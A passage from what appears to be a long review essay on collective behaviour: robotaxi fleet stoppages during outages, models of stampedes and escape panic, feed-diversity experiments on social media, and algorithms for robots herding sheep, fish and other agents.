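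Robotaxi fleets provide the most direct comparison. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests that led to a backlog. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, while the company had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Even if every assistant had been on duty and available to San Francisco, there would have been about 11 cars for each one.

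The company's data show 1,593 stoppages, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) adds that each lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that the stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. The shared cause was a cautious rule that every car applied on the same evening. Congestion then made the problem worse on the streets and in the queue for help, where each request lengthened the wait for the others. No car stopped because it saw others stop. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, so identical software did not produce identical behaviour at every junction.

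The clearest case of a fleet failing all at once came in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Over a hundred Apollo Go cars, run by the Chinese company Baidu, froze and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The city had over 1,000 of them (Caixin Global, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", and TechNode (2026) cites analysts who suspect that a fault in cloud communication or in the software triggered a "safe stop". No cause has been published, so this remains a guess, but it is unlikely that the cars were copying one another, because the failure would then have spread from car to car instead of appearing across the city at once. China then suspended new licences for such vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) notes that this also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not failed.

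Congestion explains more of the gridlock on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks show. The Golden Gate Bridge was closed and crowds were leaving, so human drivers would have been stuck too. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) also reports that many people lost phone service. If the cars lost it too, they could not have called for help, which would be a shared cause in addition to the traffic.

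Flooding on 18 November 2026 was a shared hazard that stranded far fewer cars, "several" according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo stopped the service again before the next storms arrived.

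In all of these robotaxi cases the cars stopped, while in the story they charged ahead. Stopping when in doubt is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars do it on main roads. In a real wildfire, a fleet that stopped on the only road out could do more harm than one that took a wrong turn. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cites the San Francisco jams as a reason to set a minimum standard for what counts as a safe fallback, a standard he had been urging for four years.

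### Requiring a minimum number of systems

Feldman and colleagues want legal mechanisms "similar to antitrust" to guarantee a minimum number of independent systems. They do not say how many, or what would count as independent. Antitrust law deals with companies, but if the rule simply counted companies, four car makers that bought the same map would count as four independent systems, even though an error in the map could make them all fail together. A workable rule would have to be based on components: maps, sensors, cloud services and the people who answer calls for help.

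It would also be hard to check. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently. A regulator could more easily cap the share of vehicles that depend on any one component.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, all running one system that fails on one day in 1,000. When it fails, every car stops. If the cars are instead split evenly between two independent systems with that same failure rate, half the cars stop on about two days in 1,000, and all of them stop on one day in a million. If joint failures are ten times more common than independence predicts, as in the Knight and Leveson experiment, all the cars stop on one day in 100,000. The average is one stopped car per day in every case, so variety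 splits the same total amount of failure into smaller outages. A second system is worthwhile if the city can clear 500 stalled cars but not 1,000, and if that system is about as reliable as the first, which the notorious car in the story would not be.

California has taken a different approach with a state law, AB 1777, which provides for emergency "geofences", areas that driverless cars must avoid when first responders ask. On the ridge road, a geofence would have corrected the cars' shared error because they would all have obeyed the same instruction. But a geofence depends on somebody answering the request, and during the power cut one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Wang reports that in March 2026 Waymo told a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors that it can now send instructions directly to its cars in a regional outage. A mistaken instruction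 would also reach all of them, so a second company with its own channel would still provide some protection.

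## Mixed crowds: what a minority that does not follow can do

A city with two makes of robotaxi keeps some cars moving when one make fails. Variety might also help against a stampede, which agents cause by copying one another. Feldman and colleagues tested this by mixing two kinds of agent in one run. They gave 90% of the agents a social influence horizon as large as the whole space, which on its own produces a stampede. The other 10% were nomads, with a horizon of zero. They based the ratio on research on exploration in nature and on a study of browser logs, in which about a tenth of people read a variety of news.

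The followers stayed clustered but rarely reached the barrier. They kept drifting back towards the centre, which Feldman and colleagues called startling. They explained that nomads never change course in response to other agents, so they end up spread over the whole space, and that seeing them draws the group to the middle.

### Where the pull could come from

The printed equations align agents' headings but do not draw agents together. A nomad that is in the middle of the space and heading east turns the followers east, even if they are already at the eastern edge.

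The nomads' headings do not point inward on average either. Nomads travel in straight lines and bounce off the barrier, so once they have spread out, about as many are heading outward as inward at any given place. Early in a run, more are heading outward than inward, because any nomad that has left the starting area and has not yet bounced must be heading outward.

The nomads are also outnumbered nine to one. Ninety aligned arrows of length 1 add up to a length of 90, while ten pointing in random directions typically add up to about 3, which tilts the average heading by 2° at most. As the nomads bounce, this changing tilt could make the group curve slowly and reach the barrier later, but it would not bring the group back to the middle.

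The explanation works much better if the simulator kept Reynolds's cohesion rule, as it probably did. If the followers are 8 units from the centre and the ten nomads are scattered evenly around it, the average position of all hundred agents is 7.2 units out. The rule therefore pulls every follower inward, and the pull grows as the group moves further away. A simple test would be to confine the nomads to one corner. If their positions matter, the group should settle nearer that corner.

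In either case, the nomads help only because the simulated danger is at the edge and the centre is safe. Nomads do not sense danger any better than followers do, so if there were a fire in the centre, they would draw the group into it. For opinions, Feldman and colleagues describe the effect as a nudge back towards "average" beliefs, which helps only if the average is closer to the truth than where the group was heading.

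In *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes*, Feldman and colleagues claim that a few diverse agents enlarge the space so that the group can be nudged off its path, slow the stampede by giving its members more to compute, and draw away the less rigid members. The nomad experiment supports only the first claim. The followers stayed in a tight cluster, so the nomads drew nobody away, and nothing in the printed equations makes agents slow down when they have more to compute. The experiment also tested only one ratio of nomads to followers, so it doesn't show how few nomads would be enough.

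### Searching and following in a smoky room

Agents that do not follow others are more valuable when there is something to find. *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000) simulated 90 people in a smoke-filled room 15 metres square. The room had two doors, each 1.5 metres wide, and people could find a door only by coming within 2 metres of it. Each person began by walking in a random direction and turned back on reaching a wall.

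A single number, p, controlled how much people followed each other:

new direction = (1 − p) × own direction + p × average direction of neighbours

The result is then rescaled to an arrow of length one. Suppose a person wants to go towards 0° and all the neighbours are heading towards 90°. If p is 0.4, the person's own direction has a weight of 0.6 and the neighbours' direction has a weight of 0.4, so the person heads towards 34°. If p is 0.8, the person heads towards 76°. A person with a p of 0 is a nomad, and one with a p of 1 follows the neighbours completely, as Vicsek's agents do.

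Unlike Feldman's rule, this one helpfully gives a person's own direction more weight when the neighbours disagree, because their average arrow is then short. Feldman's agents turn just as fast for a slight majority as for a unanimous crowd.

Helbing and colleagues counted how many people escaped within 30 seconds at different values of p. When p was low, people found a door only by accident. When p was high, the crowd tended to move together and jam at one door, leaving the other nearly unused. One would expect this from the earlier models, since everyone within 5 metres counted as a neighbour, which is about 31 people at this density. The most people escaped at an intermediate value of p, where some people found the doors and others followed them.

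Everyone in the smoky room had the same p, so every person both searched and followed, whereas Feldman's population was split into agents that only followed and agents that never did. The smoky room is often taken as support for having a few independent members in a group, but this makes it a slightly different test. A split population might not do as well in the smoky room. A lone searcher who finds a door goes through it, and can influence only the people within 5 metres before leaving. Those people copy directions without knowing who has seen a door, so they are just as likely to copy somebody who is lost.

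### Hurrying through a door

The simulated people also have bodies. Each one accelerates towards a desired speed and keeps a small distance from others. When two people touch, one contact force pushes their compressed bodies apart, and another, friction, makes it hard for them to slide past each other.

Helbing and colleagues used these forces to simulate 200 people leaving a room through a door 1 metre wide. As the desired speed rose to about 1.5 metres per second, the room emptied sooner. Above that speed, people pressed together in front of the door and friction locked them into an arch, much as grain can block a funnel. They then got out in bursts, whenever an arch broke, and the room took longer to empty. The researchers call this the "faster-is-slower effect". The effect can reinforce itself, because people kept waiting become impatient and push harder.

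*Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) reports mixed results from experiments with real people. In one experiment, people told to leave forcefully, but without aggression, got out significantly faster than people who left calmly and patiently. Haghani and Ronchi suggest that ordinary pushing may never be hard enough to reach the point where the simulated crowd slows down. This is difficult to check because nobody can measure how fast a person stuck in a crowd wants to move.

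### The dispute over panic

Helbing and colleagues called p the "panic parameter", and crowd researchers have objected to the word "panic" more than to the model. Haghani and Ronchi counted 37 uses of "panic" in the paper and ten of "herding", which the paper uses to mean following. They also found that the paper cites an article called *The myth of panic* to support the statement that fires sometimes trigger panic. It cites a study of deaths before a concert by the rock band The Who to support the statement that stampedes can arise from a rush for seats. That study found no sign of a stampede and concluded that panic had not caused the deaths. Most of the competition it found was among people trying to escape a crush.

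*Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), a survey by Helbing and Anders Johansson, had already given a partial answer. It puts "panic" in quotation marks and says the simulations do not assume that people in emergencies behave relentlessly or asocially, "although they sometimes do". This is a retreat from the 2000 paper, which listed "relentless mass behaviour" as typical of panicking people. Helbing and Johansson still assume that people become nervous, try to move faster and copy their neighbours when they do not know what to do.

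The critics seem to be right about the word, but the smoky-room simulation doesn't depend on it, because the rule works the same way whether people copy each other out of terror or because they don't know the building. The simulation cannot show how large p is in a real fire. The experiments that Haghani and Ronchi review suggest that people do copy others to some extent, depending on the size of the crowd, how well they know the place and how urgent the situation seems, but that they weigh other things too. Real crowds may therefore be in the middle of the range, where people do best in the model.

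### Why groups may come to follow too much

Torney, Lorenzi and colleagues (2015), in *Social information use and the evolution of unresponsiveness in collective systems*, found that natural selection in their model overshoots the mixture of searching and following that works best.

Their agents must keep guessing the current state of an environment that alternates between two states. Each agent has its own noisy reading, which lags after a change, and sees the current guesses of a few randomly chosen neighbours, usually four or eight. It combines the two using ω, the probability it assumes each neighbour has of being right, so at ω = 0.5 the neighbours' guesses have no effect.

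The agent cancels opposing guesses among its neighbours, and each remaining guess multiplies the odds for its side by ω / (1 − ω). For example, an agent's own reading might favour "down" by 3 to 1 when all four of its neighbours have guessed "up". If ω is 0.55, the four guesses multiply the odds of "up" by about 2.2, and the agent stays with "down". If ω is 0.6, the factor is about 5.1, and the agent switches to "up". The agent treats the four guesses as independent, although some neighbours may only have copied others.

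Moderate trust made the agents more accurate than if each had pooled several independent readings of its own, because a neighbour's guess also carries information from that neighbour's neighbours. With a little more trust, accuracy fell steeply, until the whole group was locked into one answer and right only half the time.

Torney and colleagues then let ω evolve. More accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited their parent's ω with small random changes. The population evolved past the value of ω at which the group was most accurate and settled near the edge of the collapse. Groups at that point ignored a change in the environment for some time and then switched all at once.

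This happens because what is good for one agent conflicts with what is good for the group. Just after the environment changes, most agents are wrong, so trusting neighbours is a mistake. Once the group has caught up, trusting them works very well. If this second period lasts much longer than the first, an agent gains by trusting its neighbours slightly more than the others do. But when every agent does this, the group takes longer to catch up after the next change. Selection does not prevent the delay, because each agent causes only a tiny part of it and the harm is spread across the whole group.

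These results give little reason to expect a useful minority of nomads to appear by itself. In runs with larger mutations, populations became more independent again, but only after they had stopped responding altogether, a failure that independent agents might have prevented. Once that had happened, agents that trusted their own readings had an advantage again.

How much harm the overshoot does depends on the problem. Mann, Bailey and Codling (2024), in *Accuracy, rationality and specialization in a generalized model of collective navigation*, also found that self-interested agents give too little weight to their surroundings, this time when estimating the direction of a distant target. Applying their formulas to ten agents that see each other's estimates ten times more precisely than they sense the target shows that the group does best if each agent gives its own new reading a weight of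 about 2.4%. Self-interest lowers that weight to about 0.8%, which makes the typical error around 30% larger, though still less than a tenth of the error an agent would make alone. The harm is mild partly because the target never moves, so the group loses nothing by being slow to notice changes.

In other models, evolution keeps groups alert. *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* (Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2015) simulated animals looking for food that moved unpredictably. Their populations evolved to a point where small individual responses could change what the whole group did. Torney and Couzin worked on both papers, so the different results come from different assumptions about the environment and the animals rather than a disagreement between research groups.

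Changing what individuals are rewarded for can reduce the conflict, at least among people. In *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, participants searching an arena for rewards relied on information from each other more than was good for the group, but did so less when they were rewarded for the group's results.

### Putting variety into people's feeds

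Feldman and colleagues propose adding the missing variety from outside, which they call diversity injection. A social media site would add random, non-political, easy-to-verify material to its users' feeds, like the "random article" link on Wikipedia. Many people would see the same item at the same time, as they do with the drawings on Google's home page. The model is the public service announcement, which American broadcasters carried as part of their duty to the public in return for using the airwaves.

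The paper deliberately does not propose showing people the other side's arguments. It argues that counter-narratives may not work because groups often define themselves by what they oppose. The simulation could not have revealed this problem, because an agent that averages headings always turns at least slightly towards the agents it can see, and no rule lets it turn away from an agent it dislikes.

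People can move away from the views an automated account shows them. In October 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, for *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). They offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. It reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposite side. Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimate was 0.60 for Republicans who could answer every question about the messages, though that group had only 53 people. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but the change could easily be chance.

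This supports the warning about counter-narratives, but it doesn't show that unrelated material would do better. Bail and colleagues point out that the cause could have been seeing more politics of any kind, or seeing messages from elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. A third group following an account about an unrelated topic, such as astronomy, would have helped to separate these possibilities.

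The closest thing to a test of random content is *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), an experiment in India with a video platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with randomly chosen posts. These users saw 27% fewer toxic posts over a month, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. They were 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they did see, which suggests that the people who wanted such material went looking for it. Their political attitudes afterwards did not differ measurably from those of other users, in a survey that could detect a change of 5 percentage points.

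However, random posts from a platform differ from the diversity injection that Feldman and colleagues had in mind. The random posts included the platform's political and abusive material, so users who had previously seen very little of it saw more (13 toxic posts in a month instead of 10). They also replaced the whole feed, whereas diversity injection would add an occasional item.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to adding reliable material. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. One of their five treatments added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed. It reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations, a real but very small effect. Across all five treatments, the gap between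 how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Users shown the added news also reported worse experiences on the platforms and did not score any higher on questions about the news. The items were about public affairs and matched to each user's interests, so they were neither opposing views nor the unrelated material that Feldman and colleagues proposed. None of these experiments tested that proposal as written.

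Changing the tone of a feed, or removing accounts from it, has worked at least as well as adding variety. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users, which shifted feelings towards the other party by more than 2 points out of 100 within ten days. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* found that paying people to unfollow such influencers improved their feelings towards the other party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Unfollowing is closer to removing a few very influential agents from a simulation than to adding nomads.

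Diversity injection may still be worth pursuing even though its effects on individuals are small. These experiments changed the feeds of scattered people while their friends saw the usual posts, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such trials can miss effects that arise only when a whole population changes. In the Feldman model, the other 89 followers would pull back one who was briefly nudged off course. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because the people who write the posts would adapt, but their design could not measure this. A fairer test would randomly assign whole online communities, show some of them the same unrelated items every day, and see whether their members' views moved apart.

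## Driving a group with a few herders

Sheep bunch together when a threat approaches, so one dog can move eighty or more of them as a group. Diversity injection is meant to weaken this tendency to bunch. Engineers would like robots to herd livestock, birds near runways and other robots in the same way. Most of their methods rely on repelling the targets, so a herder moves to the side of its target opposite the goal and approaches from there.

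To herd one target, a herder has to do little more than stand behind it and push. With a hundred targets, the herder also has to decide which one to stand behind, and every push may scatter the others.

### Collecting and driving

In *Solving the shepherding problem* (2014), Strömbom, Mann and colleagues simulated a single shepherd that collects strays while the flock is too spread out and drives the flock once it is compact.

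A simulated sheep more than 65 metres from the shepherd grazes, which means that it stands still apart from an occasional small random move. Within 65 metres, it works out a new heading by adding five arrows:

new heading = 0.5 × its old heading + 1.05 × the direction to its neighbours' centre + 2 × the direction away from sheep that are too close + 1 × the direction away from the shepherd + 0.3 × a random direction

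Each direction is a vector of length one. The neighbours are the n nearest sheep, and "too close" means within 2 metres. The sheep then moves 1 metre in the direction of the sum, whatever the sum's length. The rule includes Reynolds's separation and cohesion but not his alignment. *Transparent Machine Education of Neural Networks for Swarm Shepherding Using Curriculum Design* (2019) points out that a sheep in this model tends to keep its own previous heading instead of matching its neighbours'.

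Suppose a sheep has been walking north, the shepherd is due west of it, and the centre of the sheep's neighbours is due north. Without the random part, the sum is 1 east and 1.55 north, so the sheep heads 57° north of east. If another sheep is 1 metre to the north, that adds 2 to the south, and the sheep heads 24° south of east. Avoiding a collision has the largest weight. The pull of the flock is slightly stronger than the push from the shepherd, because real sheep gather when a dog appears instead of scattering at once.

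The shepherd moves 1.5 metres per time step, half as fast again as the sheep, and follows these rules:

1. If any sheep is within 6 metres, stand still, because coming closer tends to split the flock.
2. Otherwise, find the flock's centre (the average position of all N sheep) and the sheep furthest from it.
3. If that sheep is further from the centre than f(N) = r × N^(2/3), go to the collecting point. This is a distance r beyond the stray, on the line from the centre through the stray.
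4. If not, go to the driving point. This is r × √N behind the centre, on the line from the goal through the centre.

Here r is 2 metres, the distance at which sheep avoid each other. The radius of a flock packed into a perfect circle grows with √N. Since N^(2/3) grows faster, the test in rule 3 allows the shepherd to keep driving a flock that is somewhat irregular.

A flock of 64 sheep, for example, might have its centre 60 metres east and 80 metres north of the goal. The limit on a sheep's distance from the centre is 2 × 16 = 32 metres. The furthest sheep is 24 metres east and 32 metres south of the centre, which puts it 40 metres away, so the shepherd has to collect it. The collecting point is 42 metres from the centre in the same direction, or 85.2 metres east and 46.4 metres north of the goal. From there, the shepherd pushes the stray back towards the others. Once every sheep is within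 32 metres of the centre, the shepherd heads for the driving point, 2 × 8 = 16 metres behind the centre, at 69.6 metres east and 92.8 metres north of the goal.

Sheep on the flanks drift outwards as the flock moves, so the shepherd keeps breaking off to fetch them, first on one side and then the other. Real dogs weave from side to side in the same way. Earlier programmers wrote the weaving into their models, but here it comes from switching between driving the flock and fetching strays.

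### How well it works, and whether dogs do it

Strömbom and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each combination of flock size and number of neighbours each sheep responded to, and gave the shepherd 8,000 time steps. The shepherd always succeeded if each sheep was attracted to at least about 53% of the flock. In flocks of up to about 30, it rarely succeeded below that level. In larger flocks it sometimes did, but it rarely succeeded with a flock of 100 where each sheep responded to only five others. Such flocks tend to break into separate groups.

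This is close to the condition for a stampede in the Feldman model, where agents ran away together once each responded to a large share of the population. When each agent responds to that many others, a single herder can also move the whole group.

For flocks that do break up, the researchers tried a shepherd that attends only to the 20 nearest sheep it can see and brings the flock in group by group. With 201 sheep, each attracted to 20 neighbours, it delivered the whole flock in 56 of 100 runs. It usually failed by getting stuck between two groups. With 200 sheep, it still brought in about 80% of them on average. The paper's discussion calls this a success rate of about 80%, which is much higher than the share of runs in which the shepherd delivered the whole flock.

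The comparison with real animals used three trials on a South Australian farm, in which 46 merino sheep and one Australian Kelpie wore satellite trackers. The dog received little instruction beyond "bring them home". Both the dog and the simulated shepherd were most often about 10 metres from the centre of the flock, and they split their time between driving and collecting in similar proportions.

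This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that dogs follow the algorithm. The researchers adjusted several settings to match the real animals, including halving r to 1 metre, and they had only three trials with one dog and one flock, so a different rule might fit just as well. The algorithm also assumes that a dog can judge the gaps between sheep, which the researchers suggest testing by tracking dogs' eyes.

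### Targets that do not flock

Cohesion makes a flock easier to herd. The herder can aim at the centre of the flock instead of following every member. When the herder approaches a stray from outside, the stray returns both because the herder pushes it towards the flock and because the flock attracts it. Sheep that are already together stay together while the herder is busy elsewhere. Oil droplets and bacteria lack this cohesion and drift at random, so a herder has to fetch them separately, and those it has already delivered may wander out again.

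In *Herding stochastic autonomous agents via local control rules*, Auletta, Fiore and colleagues (2020) simulated targets of this kind. Each herder chases one target at a time, aiming for a point slightly behind it on the side away from the goal. If the target is 5 units from the centre of the goal, the herder aims for a point 6 units away, and the target retreats inwards. The herder travels around the goal instead of across it to avoid scattering the targets already there.

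The herders also have to divide the targets among themselves. Auletta and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, and the table gives their results for three herders.

| Strategy | Which target a herder chases | Average time to gather 7 targets | Successes in 50 trials with 60 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global search | The furthest one that no other herder is chasing | 5.9 | 49 |
| Fixed sectors | The furthest in its own permanent slice of the plane | 19.6 | 13 |
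| Leader-follower | The furthest in a slice that turns as one leading herder moves | 11.2 | 8 |
| Peer-to-peer | The furthest in a slice that ends halfway to the next herder on each side | 10.1 | 30 |

The paper favours the peer-to-peer strategy as the best compromise, partly because its herders travelled about a third less than those using global search in the trials with 60 targets. But the peer-to-peer herders failed in 20 of those 50 trials, while those using global search failed once. Global search looks clearly better for anyone who needs all the targets delivered.

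The researchers assume that herders know where everything is, so the rules are less local than the paper's title suggests. The starting positions were also easy, because every target began only one pen's radius outside the pen. A further test used detailed models of a real robot in a simulator called Gazebo, though the paper describes it as a test on "commercially available robotic agents". Two of these simulated robots gathered three others in less than 500 seconds.

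### How many herders does a group need?

In *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems*, Lama and di Bernardo (2024) also limited how far the herders can see. Each herder considers the targets within its sensing range, ignores any that are closer to another herder it can see, and picks the one furthest from the goal. It then moves to a point just behind that target. If it sees no targets, it heads for the goal. The herders' speed is 8 units, only slightly above a fleeing target's maximum of 7.5.

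A population of targets is herdable if a given number of herders can bring it to a goal. Lama and di Bernardo require the herders to deliver a set share of the targets, such as 99%, in a finite time. They then looked for the smallest number of herders that could do this for each number of targets.

When the herders could see everything, the minimum number needed grew with the square root of the number of targets. If 10 herders are just enough for 100 targets, about 20 should be enough for 400. Lama and di Bernardo explain this by geometry. The targets fill a disc, while the herders spread out around its edge. Doubling the disc's width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edge. This explanation is rough at best, because the disc in their simulations stayed the same size and became more crowded. In a later review, di Bernardo claims only that the number of herders needed grows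 more slowly than the number of targets.

With limited sensing, the square-root rule held only above a certain number of targets. Below that number, the task required extra herders, so a smaller group could be harder to herd than a larger one. This happens because the herders lose track of distant targets. In a crowded disc, a herder chasing one target soon comes within sight of another further out and can work its way to the edge, but if the targets are sparse, it may bring in all those it can see and never discover the rest.

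To predict where this happens, Lama and di Bernardo draw what they call a herdability graph. Each target is a dot, and a line joins any two targets within one sensing range of each other. A herder can travel along these lines without losing sight of the next target. When there are few targets, the graph consists of small, separate clusters. As more targets are added at random, the clusters merge, and around a critical density one of them quickly grows to include nearly all the dots, a change physicists call percolation.

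On a large plane, percolation happens when each dot has on average about 4.5 others within range. In a disc with a radius of 50, a sensing range of 10 covers 1/25 of the area, so percolation would take roughly 4.5 × 25, or about 110 targets. A sensing range of 20 covers four times as much, so about 28 targets would be enough. Lama and di Bernardo (2023), in *Preliminary results on the herdability of complex multiagent systems via local information*, found a change of this size in simulations with slightly different rules, where doubling the sensing range from 10 to 20 cut the threshold from about 100 targets to about 25.

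The graph's predictions are approximate because it uses only the targets' starting positions and ignores how they move. A simplified version of the problem on a line supports the idea behind the graph, since the herders reliably surround all the targets only if no gap between targets is wider than the sensing range. This suggests that a group could protect itself from short-sighted herders by spreading out, though it would lose whatever it gains from staying together.

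### Better plans, poorer eyesight

The herders described so far follow hand-written rules, and better rules may exist. Optimal control instead calculates the movements that minimize a chosen quantity. *Emergent Strategies for Shepherding a Flock* (2022) minimized a quantity based on the flock's area, direction and distance from the goal, and obtained three distinct styles of herding, which it calls driving, droving and mustering.

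Brown, Garrity and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding*, looked for the paths that minimize the sum of the squared distances of sheep and dogs from the pen and the squared accelerations of the dogs. This means solving eight linked equations for every animal, so two dogs and one sheep need 24, and Strömbom's single dog with 46 sheep would need 376. Even with 24, the standard solver often failed to converge until the researchers improved it and gave it a good first guess.

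A quicker method treats the sheep's response as linear near their current position and keeps recalculating. It worked with four dogs and three sheep in simulation. But the push from a dog rises very steeply at close range, where the linear approximation is poor, and some dogs ended up on top of a sheep, hardly moving it. This got worse when sheep outnumbered dogs, which is the case herding is meant to handle. These sheep do not attract each other, so they are harder to herd than Strömbom's. Still, a few simple rules currently handle far larger groups than calculating the optimum does.

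Li, Ogura and Wakamiya (2025), in *Swarm shepherding using bearing-only measurements*, studied how little information a herder needs. Each shepherd sees only the directions to the goal and to the left and right edges of the flock, not their distances, and takes the direction midway between the edges as the direction of the flock's centre. If the centre and the goal are less than 60° apart in its view, the shepherd is roughly behind the flock and drives it by moving towards one edge and then the other. Otherwise, it circles the flock until the angle is below 60°.

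In simulations with 110 sheep in three flocks, small teams of shepherds often failed, but larger teams reached a 100% success rate. To do so, the shepherds had to share the direction in which each saw the flock's centre. Without this, they repeated each other's movements, and adding more shepherds did not help. The shepherds also cannot detect when they have finished, so the simulation does this for them.

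### Learned herders and herding by density

Programs can also learn to herd by trial and error. Di Bernardo's review describes a two-level system by Napolitano and colleagues (2025). The upper level plans, and learned policies at the lower level carry out the movements, even when the herders see only part of the scene and the targets move unpredictably. Punzo and colleagues (2025) trained a herder to drive in a very simple setting with a single obstacle. The same policy then worked in complicated settings with many agents, without collisions or further training. The review reports no robot trials of either system.

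People who play herding video games tend to converge on similar paths, first approaching a target and then pushing it towards the pen. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) builds a herder from equations that describe these paths and compares it with learned herders as a team-mate for people.

Planning for each target separately becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. Density-level control instead treats the population as something like a fluid, with a density at each point and an equation for how that density changes. A controller compares the current density with the desired one and calculates how fast and in which direction a herder at each point should move. Each herder then follows the velocity calculated for its own position. The calculation is no harder for ten thousand targets than for a hundred.

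Di Bernardo's group first applied this method to controllable agents that steer target agents by repelling them, and derived the minimum number of controllable agents needed for a desired arrangement. When disturbances disrupted the plan, correcting it based on the targets' actual density reduced the remaining error by up to 90%. Di Lorenzo and colleagues extended the method to shepherding in 2025.

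The fluid equations must also describe how herders choose their targets when they make that choice themselves. Lama and colleagues (2025) had each herder aim at a weighted average of the targets it can see, where a target at distance d from the goal has a weight of e^(γd). If two targets are 10 and 12 units from the goal, they get equal weight when γ = 0, while the farther one gets 88% of the weight when γ = 1 and almost all of it when γ = 5. Whether the targets gather or spread evenly depends partly on how the herders choose.

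The mathematical guarantees apply to densities, and a density means very little when there are only three herders. Di Bernardo acknowledges that nobody has properly measured the errors that come from applying the guarantees to a limited number of agents. The group has tested density control with up to 100 agents, a few of them real robots and the rest virtual. Every agent received its own commands, so these experiments tested the method on hardware but did not test herding.

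### A person, a helper and a swarm

Shepherds give their dogs short commands such as "come-bye" (circle clockwise), and the dog decides how to move. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tested whether this division of labour also suits robots in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*. In 90-second virtual reality trials, 24 people used a simulated helper to herd 25 agents that followed Reynolds's rules and fled from the helper. People steered the helper with a joystick in one condition and pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop" in the other.

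People using the buttons penned about 20 of the 25 agents on average, against about 10 with the joystick. They also rated the work as less demanding, at 9.7 against 11.9 on a 21-point scale. The buttons probably worked better because their commands refer to the shape of the flock. "Drive", for example, sends the helper to a point behind the flock, slightly farther from the centre than the outermost agent, and updates that point as the flock changes shape.

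Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick, some because they liked being in control, and 14 suggested combining the two. Both sets of controls worked better on cohesive flocks. The researchers had expected the buttons to help most with loose flocks but did not find this. Loose flocks kept splitting, and even one stray agent could shift the calculated centre, so the program had to ignore groups of fewer than three. The study used no physical robots, and the helper always had every agent's position.

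### Steering a herd away from danger

Sometimes herders only need to keep a herd away from dangers whose locations aren't known in advance. Van Havermaet, Simoens and colleagues (2023), in *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments*, simulated robots that surround a school of 100 fish and watch for hazards such as pollution. Defenders can use similar closed formations to trap attackers.

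The fish flee from any robot within 19 units. The robots normally stay just outside that distance to avoid disturbing the school, and they space themselves less than 38 units apart so no fish can slip between them. A robot that detects a danger warns its neighbours, which relay the warning. The robots on the side facing the danger then move within 19 units of the fish to drive the school away, while the others keep their distance.

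Ten robots were usually too few to surround the school of fish, but twenty always succeeded if the school did not split. Extra robots did no harm. How easily the school split depended on which neighbours each fish responded to.

Simulated fish hardly ever separated when they responded to their seven nearest neighbours and occasionally to a random distant one. Strömbom's sheep needed to respond to far more neighbours, half of the flock. The two models are not directly comparable because the fish also align with each other, but a few long-distance links may hold a group together about as well as many short ones.

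In the main test, a new danger appeared in front of the school about every 150 time steps. Twenty robots kept all of these fish safe, and did equally well with fish that responded to their 50 nearest neighbours. When fish responded to everyone within a fixed distance, it usually took 40 robots to keep them all safe. When they responded only to fish that weren't hidden behind others, some still swam into danger even with 40 robots. Van Havermaet and colleagues suspect that turns spread too slowly through such a school, and the problem did not occur with only ten fish.

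### Noise, obstacles and targets that stop reacting

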